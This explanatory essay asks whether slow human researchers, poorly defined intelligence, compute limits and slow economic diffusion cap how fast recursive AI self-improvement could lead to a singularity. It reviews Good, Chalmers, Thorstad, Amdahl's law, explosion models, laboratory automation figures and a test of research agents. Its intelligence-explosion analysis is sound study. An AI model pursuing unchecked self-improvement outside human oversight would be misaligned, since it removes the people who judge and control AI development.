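# Do human nature, the definition of intelligence and capitalism limit how fast a singularity can happen?

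## What is a singularity, and what could slow one down?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress, driven by artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI, accelerates beyond what people can follow or steer. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without bound, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero, though most writers on the subject do not expect anything to become literally infinite. They expect a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research.

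Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, while other people doubt that one will ever happen. Three of their doubts don't depend on how good chips become. The first is that AI can't advance much faster than human pace, because people are too slow and reluctant and AI research still relies on them too much. The second is that intelligence is too poorly defined for anyone to increase it without limit. The third is that consumer capitalism slows AI development, either by steering it towards whatever sells or by putting paying customers out of work. All three are easiest to understand as replies to an argument from the 1960s.

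### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that some writers date to 1966. Good (1966) began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.

1. Suppose that somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
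3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on down the line. Good's name for this run is an "intelligence explosion", and it leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 3 is sound if people built the first machine, because that machine was the best that human designers could manage and it is a better designer than they are. Step 4 requires more, because the second machine has to improve on itself. That may be harder than the task the first machine faced, so the second machine has to be enough of a better designer than the first to make up the difference. Good's definition does not guarantee that. The steps also don't specify how long a generation takes, which could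 be a day or thirty years.

Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but doesn't affect his conditional argument. The condition is demanding, though. A machine that outdoes people at nine tenths of machine design is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and people still have to do the remaining tenth.

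### A jump or a curve

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the most abrupt version of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Once it existed, he expected change to be faster than in any earlier technical revolution. Its arrival might surprise even the researchers responsible, and he placed the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two) after that".

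Vinge's reason was a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world, over generations, whereas people can try them out in their heads, thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials even faster would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies. This one gives some reason to expect a large change but much less reason to expect it within days, because an idea that takes a second to think of may take a month to test.

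In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead described progress as a smooth curve. He argued that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so the rate of progress keeps growing, and he estimated that it doubles about every ten years. A century of progress at the pace of 2001 would then take only 25 years, counting ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times and five at eight times. He found the same pattern in computing, where the speed that a given sum of money buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argued that when one technique reaches its limits, another replaces it, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and some new method to continue the trend.

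Kurzweil's singularity is the period when this curve becomes almost vertical. It will look like a sudden break to people whose minds have not been enhanced, but mathematically he saw "no discontinuity, no rupture", and the growth rates stay finite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, complained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people mix these ideas together. The ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends a trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human designers will not speed it up, which contradicts Good, and that we can predict what those designers will do, which contradicts Vinge. The difference matters for limits because a single slow step can keep a change from happening within days but barely affect a trend that spans decades.

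### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument as a philosopher would, with definitions and numbered premises. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (He assumes for the moment that one can compare intelligence across systems, and later restates the argument without it.) In slightly different words, the argument runs:

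1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to imitate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise relies on the idea that engineers can usually improve a method that has just worked. Chalmers thinks this is true of machine learning but not of copying a brain, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. The third premise is Good's loop.

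Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he chose these figures to be conservative. He did not think "within years" unreasonable for the later steps, though he would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040. A limit that stretched each step from two years to twenty would therefore be compatible with his conclusion but not with Vinge's.

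A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle. He deliberately kept the term narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly empty if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent a singularity. Even so, the exception for defeaters is broad enough that someone who predicts a lasting government ban on the research can accept all four lines of the argument and still expect no singularity.

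Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis the weakest part of his argument. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he suggests that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this small difference let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one observation from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He also doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small, and notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but far worse at designing computers. Thorstad seems right about the example, which leaves the thesis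 with little support but doesn't show that it is false.

### What accelerates, and how fast

Thorstad requires any singularity claim to name a quantity, and at least three are relevant here. AI capability is what a system can do. The use of AI is how far people, firms and governments have put it to work. Economic output is the value of everything an economy produces. One can grow without the others. For example, a laboratory that keeps its best system to itself raises only capability. If firms install last year's software, use rises without any gain in capability. Output may hardly change in either case. Vinge described something similar when he wrote that technical progress without superhuman minds would bring a glut of riches, "never properly absorbed".

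Computing power is a fourth quantity, and people often mistake it for the first. Thorstad counts 3,500 transistors in the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion in those of 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent over that period. Kurzweil's doubling times for computing measure the growth of an input to AI, and they give the speed of AI progress only if capability grows at the same rate.

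"Fast" is also ambiguous, and doubling times are the easiest way to clarify it. If some measure of capability takes two years to double for the first time, its growth after that depends on how long each later doubling takes.

| Pattern | 2 times the start | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | About 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing: each doubling takes twice as long as the one before | 2 years | 6 years | 14 years | 30 years | 2,046 years |
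| Exponential: every doubling takes two years | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| Accelerating: each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.75 years | just under 4 years |

The slowing row shows straight-line growth, in which capability rises by half its starting value every year, so each gain is a smaller percentage of what already exists. In the exponential row, the yearly gains get bigger but the percentage stays constant, and whether that counts as acceleration depends on the definition. In the last row, the percentage rises too. This curve is called hyperbolic, and it would reach infinity at four years.

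Chalmers recounts that Yudkowsky sketched this series in 1996. If AI systems design computers, and doubling computer speed takes two years of the designers' own thinking time, then each doubling also speeds up the designers, and the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. Physics rules out reaching infinite speed, but Chalmers argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the series could run a long way before it stopped.

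The three rows differ in one number, the exponent a in a growth rate proportional to x^a, where x is capability so far. Growth is linear when a = 0 and exponential when a = 1, and the accelerating row has a = 2. With any value above 1, even 1.1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. This helps to explain why *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models. The outcome depends heavily on this exponent, which nobody has measured well. If it is 0.9 instead of 1.1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

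Past hyperbolic growth also doesn't show that more will follow. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to population data and predicted that the population would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

### What a limit can do to the loop

Some limits would stop the feedback loop altogether. Chalmers gives the example of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, the total gain would be about 21%. A loop that yields 10% every time, by contrast, would pass a hundredfold gain in the forty-ninth generation. Both loops begin with the same improvement, so an observer could not tell them apart after the first round.

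Other limits only slow the loop by making each round wait for something, and the length of the wait depends on what AI is improving. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. A round of software improvement takes as long as training a new model, while a round of chip production has to wait for new factories. If better software alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, software and chip technology together might still do it, but more slowly.

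A limit may also delay the loop's effects on society without slowing the loop itself. A medicine that an AI system designs in an afternoon still has to go through trials on patients, and a firm may take years to reorganise around a new tool. Even long delays of this kind slow AI research only where it depends on the rest of the economy for money, electricity or chips.

The three doubts about people, intelligence and capitalism would have different effects if true. Slow adoption by firms seems at first to cause only a delay, while slow human researchers would slow the loop of self-improvement that Good described. If "more intelligent" has no meaning beyond a certain point, the loop stops there, although particular abilities might go on improving. Markets that favour the wrong products would slow research, and markets that ran out of customers could end its funding.

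### The bottleneck rule

How much can one slow step hold back a process when everything else gets faster? Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that become s times faster, and 1 − p is the share spent on tasks that don't speed up. Suppose AI makes 90 days of work in a 100-day research project 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten days remain, so the project takes 10.09 days and is 9.9 times faster. Making the same 90 days of work a million times faster would barely improve on this, because the remaining ten days limit the overall speed-up to a factor of ten. Raising p helps more. If 99 of the 100 days of work become 1,000 times faster, the project takes 1.1 days, a speed-up of about 91 times.

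Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against the singularity, crediting the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. He adds that better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. He concludes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in another makes the much stronger claim that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

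If a tenth of the work in the table's accelerating row stays at human speed, and each doubling of capability makes the other nine tenths twice as fast, the first doubling still takes two years. The second takes about 13 months instead of 12, and the third about 8 months instead of 6. Capability grows a thousandfold in 5.6 years instead of 4, compared with 20 years without feedback. After that, each doubling takes about 2.4 months. The bottleneck therefore stops the acceleration, consistent with Thorstad's stronger statement, but growth continues exponentially at ten times the original pace, which most people would find hard to tell from an explosion. The example assumes that discoveries never get harder to make, which favors the feedback loop.

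Amdahl's law also assumes that the work must include all the original tasks, in the same proportions, with no overlap in time. People often rearrange work to avoid a slow step, for instance by replacing some slow experiments with simulations, and then the maximum speedup is higher than the formula suggests. New slow tasks can also appear, such as checking what the fast machines have produced, and these lower the maximum.

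The ceiling holds only while part of the work stays slow. If AI makes the remaining tenth of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up in the first example rises from 9.9 to about 92. If it makes that tenth 1,000 times faster too, the whole project runs 1,000 times faster. So anyone who forecasts that AI research will speed up at most tenfold is assuming that people will keep doing the last tenth of the work at their current pace.

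## Are human researchers still the slow step in building AI?

People still choose the problems in AI research and judge the results, and they do both only as fast as they can read, think and hold meetings. Under Amdahl's law, even a small amount of this work can limit how much the whole process speeds up.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint.

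A backlog of code reviews is the easiest version of the problem to fix, because a company that trusts AI systems to review code can let them do it. Human speed matters only while people are needed to choose what to research and judge the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that the weak point in every category was the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that a new version is better than the old one. Self-improvement has worked best where a proof checker or a set of tests can decide, and worst where a system assesses itself. Better evaluators might take over checking whether a line of research succeeded, but they don't help decide which lines are worth checking.

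### The software-only explosion

The usual reply is that a single laboratory could remove people from its research without waiting for the rest of society. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how this would work.

1. A laboratory builds AI systems that can do everything its remote research staff do.
2. It runs these systems on chips it already has. Eth and Davidson expect it to be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, by several factors of ten.
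3. The automated researchers find better software, which includes model designs, training methods, data and the programs around a model.
4. With better software, the same chips can run more researchers, or more capable ones, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle doesn't require a new factory, a new customer or a change in anyone's habits outside the lab. Whether it speeds up depends on r, Eth and Davidson's term for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

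Suppose a laboratory has put in one unit of effort so far and adds a second over the next year. If r is 2, software doubles twice, and the same chips can run four times as many researchers. Doubling total effort again takes two more units, which the larger workforce supplies in six months. If r is 1, the workforce only doubles, so the next round takes another year. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 1.4, and the next round takes 17 months. The cycle therefore accelerates when r is above 1. This example assumes that the workforce grows only at the end of each round, which doesn't affect the threshold.

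For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 for r from the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures don't include, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

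The evidence for this important number is thin. Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting how many people published papers. It also measured the computing power needed to train a system instead of the power needed to run one, which determines how many automated researchers can work on one chip. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so better hardware may explain some of the gains credited to software. Eth and Davidson acknowledge these limitations.

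Their argument also starts once AI can already do all the research, so they say little about how long human researchers will limit progress or how much AI can speed it up before then.

### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) models the period in which people and AI systems share the work of building AI. The model is built from elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

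The central quantity in the model is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers can train a model to the same capability with half the computing power. Two feedback loops connect today's efficiency to the rate of further improvement:

- **The self-feedback loop** runs directly from efficiency to new improvements. Existing discoveries can make the next ones easier to find, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones.
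- **The core loop** goes through AI itself. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If s is the elasticity of the self-feedback loop, c is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and d is the elasticity of new improvements to capability, then

total elasticity = s + c × d

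If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay constant, AI progress accelerates when this total is above one. If s is 0.2 and the core loop contributes 0.6, the total is 0.8, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by only 0.8%. Progress continues, but its percentage rate falls. If the core loop contributes 0.9, the total is 1.1 and the percentage rate keeps rising. The total has the same role as the exponent a in the previous section's growth patterns.

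In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found self-feedback well below one, and studies of software suggest the same. So the core loop has to make up the difference. People can weaken that loop, because d falls if AI helps with only some parts of research and the rest wait for a human. But a laboratory where people choose every problem could still pass the threshold if AI made them productive enough. Full automation wouldn't guarantee passing it, because discoveries could become too hard to find.

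Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different method. He measures how much further improvement each improvement produces in the next development cycle, as an epidemiologist counts new infections per case. The share of the gain that remains after the whole pipeline can be high even with many people involved, provided they assess and adopt the machine's contributions efficiently, and it can be low in a highly automated laboratory if the results fail their tests.

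A loop may also pass the threshold only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs on chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. The spurt then ends unless AI can also improve the remaining parts.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the response of capability to efficiency, which they put at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.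 The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of how much each point has actually raised productivity is rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so on these figures the loop had a little under 60% of the strength it needed. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken roughly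 a tenfold gain.

The estimate of 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, since people are poor judges of their own speed. The staff who reported it were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is based on a different model. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% per point. Research also speeds up by less than human work does, because it depends on computing power as well as labour.

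The 9% could also err in the opposite direction, because it is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the gain rose evenly from zero, it would have to reach about 17% by the end to produce a fourfold total, which is above the threshold. So even if the fourfold figure were right, an average of 9% could not rule out that the loop had recently become self-sustaining.

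The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. If their other figures stay the same, the lowest estimate would raise the threshold to about 18% and the highest would lower it to about 7%, below their estimate of what AI already delivers. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

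The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, mainly because the fourfold figure looks inflated. But the gap between 9% and 15% is much smaller than the errors in either number, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to reduce those errors.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much research their systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of it. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

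These two findings are consistent. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude finished all of it instantly, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The pace of research could stay almost unchanged until the share is much higher, and then rise steeply.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, they also had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, so the system saves researchers time, but they have to stay available to help.

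AI systems have improved fastest at the parts of research that are easiest to specify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Their judgement may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing the better next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

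As part of its preparations to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI systems design and train their successors. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

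In an amended version of the filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI might soon dramatically speed up the company's progress, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Anthropic had not classified any existing model as past that threshold. It also disclosed that its staff had noticed some jumps in capability only after they finished building the models. The warning is weak evidence about timing, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and such a warning may also attract investors.

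In the same filing, Anthropic promises to keep people involved in developing models even if full automation becomes technically possible. If it keeps that promise, people could still slow the work after they are no longer needed for it. How much would depend on what they do, since approving a training run once a month takes far less time than checking each experiment.

### An independent test

Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do the choosing and judging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. Neither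 paper was public, so an AI system could not look up the answer.

Each question went to an agent, an AI system that can carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. One author from each human paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

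The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the paper on tables 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done nearly all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software around the model. Of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

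The agents' research decisions were the problem. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring several methods for the persona question, but it settled on the first one after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

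Poor judgement of results doesn't fully explain these failures. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the papers needed a new approach. AI may already be better at judging research than at acting on those judgements. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

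Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. They planned to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and these may do better.

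Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress depends on research of this kind. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes and less to a few breakthroughs. If that continues, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with agents that are excellent engineers but mediocre scientists.

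People still have an advantage over AI agents in at least some AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, but they suggest that human researchers were still a limiting step in mid-2026, though a weaker one than in 2024. The limit seems to come mostly from what researchers contribute and less from how fast they work.

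### Limits that are not human

Even if AI systems learn to do that part too, the research can still slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

Discoveries get harder to make over time, which is among Thorstad's main objections to the singularity. The standard example is computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each generation of AI researchers will have a harder job than the last.

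The chip example is a weaker objection than it seems. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on the best chips doubled more than twenty times over roughly the same decades. On Eth and Davidson's measure, that is a return of about five, far above the threshold of one. Chip research couldn't start an explosion because better chips didn't produce more chip researchers. Automated AI research would expand its own workforce, so it would accelerate unless its returns diminished considerably faster than those of chip research.

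Human researchers might still be the slow step. Once AI supplies all the research labour, slow humans no longer limit the middle and last factors of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because in the simplest version of the model each gain in efficiency adds the same percentage of researchers. The condition then depends on the return to research, which they put at 1. That is exactly the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. Thorstad's objection could therefore be decisive, but nobody has measured the return well enough to know whether progress would speed up or slow down. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

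#### Computing power for experiments

The simple version leaves out experiments, which AI researchers need to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that never directly became part of a product. A million automated researchers would have to share the laboratory's chips.

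How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In a laboratory where labour and computing power start out equally important, adding unlimited researchers but no chips would only double research output if the elasticity were 0.5. At 0.8, output would rise sixteenfold. Above 1, it would have no ceiling, because clever planning could always make up for a missing experiment.

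In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their basic model, they estimated that the two can replace each other easily. With a second model, in which experiments had to grow along with the largest AI systems of the day, they estimated that the two hardly can. They could not tell from the data which model was right.

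Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given size, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments of that size every year. Eth and Davidson rely on this, and add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. They also argue that automated researchers could design better experiments and stop the unpromising ones early. But they concede that small experiments may reveal little about much larger systems. If useful experiments have to grow as fast as algorithms improve, the laboratory can't run any more of them on the same chips.

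Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. Cunningham and colleagues cite work showing that algorithmic progress has so far been faster at large scale than at small scale, so some discoveries may be of little use until a laboratory has enough chips to exploit them. The difference could also reflect where people have looked, because developers who expect more chips every year have little reason to search for methods that don't need more. A laboratory with many automated researchers but few chips would have a strong reason to search for such methods.

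#### Time

Some research steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone "thinkism". In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), he argued that no mind could cure cancer or greatly extend life just by thinking. Somebody has to do experiments on cells and bodies, which take time to change, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on the experiments used to build it.

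Kelly's argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for AI software, where most experiments run on a computer and researchers don't have to wait for patients to age. It still applies to some extent, because a new model takes weeks or months to train.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even this milder delay has a large effect. He calls the time it takes to complete the loop once the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stays at six months, a laboratory gets ten generations in five years, and ten finite improvements make a finite total, however large each one is. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, a possibility that the usual equations leave out.

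In Burtsev's model, if each improvement leads to two equally large ones in the next cycle and a cycle takes six months, an improvement's effects can at most double every six months. More researchers and computing power can bring progress closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms would gradually shorten training. That is possible if laboratories use the savings to train faster, but they have usually preferred to train larger models.

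Once AI research no longer depends on people, computing power for experiments would probably be the first of these limits to slow it, because the number of automated researchers could grow immediately and the supply of chips could not. Diminishing returns would then determine whether progress with those chips kept accelerating, and training time would limit how fast it could go. A laboratory that could not get around the shortage would improve roughly as fast as it acquired chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so even automated research limited by chips would be fast by the standards of most industries.

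## Do people and organisations take up AI too slowly for a singularity?

Earlier technologies usually took decades to spread into everyday use, a process economists call diffusion. A new AI model changes little outside the laboratory until somebody turns it into a product, workers learn what it is good for, and employers fit it into their routines.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case that AI will spread at the usual pace for new technologies. They published it as an essay in 2025 and restated it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, whose profound effects took a long time to arrive. They expect AI's effects to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a laboratory breakthrough would not refute their argument.

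### Four stages, four speed limits

In an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan divided the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Each has its own speed limits, which he listed in slides for a World Bank conference (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*).

1. **Invention.** Researchers make the models more capable. Their habit of crowding into the same few ideas slows them down.
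2. **Product development.** Companies turn the models into software that people can rely on. A model that gets nine invoices out of ten right may be impressive, but nobody can leave it in charge of the accounts.
3. **Early use.** People find out by trial and error which tasks to hand over and how to catch the mistakes.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, industries and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan expects this stage to take the longest.

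A better model also helps with the second and third stages, because software that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision and less practice, but it helps much less with the fourth. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They apply this argument even to recursive self-improvement, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

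Their favourite example of slow habits is the "reasoning" models that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users chose one on a given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason, so users no longer had to change their habits, and use of reasoning rose sharply. A company can only do this where it controls the whole product, and an AI company doesn't control how a hospital divides work between doctors and nurses.

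### How factories took up electricity

Factory electrification is the standard historical example of slow diffusion. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through long shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, noted that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. Their share reached half about two decades later. According to Devine (1983), it was 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

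Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which brought little benefit. Many then adopted group drive, giving each group of machines its own motor. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Workers could also alter one section without stopping the rest of the plant.

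*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of this forty-year delay to factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered building would lose money by scrapping it, however good the new design was. Electricity from central power stations also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), explains that architects and engineers with experience of the new layout also had to work out its details for each kind of factory.

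The benefits then came quickly. For about thirty years, the productivity of American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year, or at most 35% in total. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by 76%, and growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries. So a technology that spreads slowly can seem to have failed for a generation and then raise productivity quickly, which makes AI's small effects so far poor evidence about its effects in 2040.

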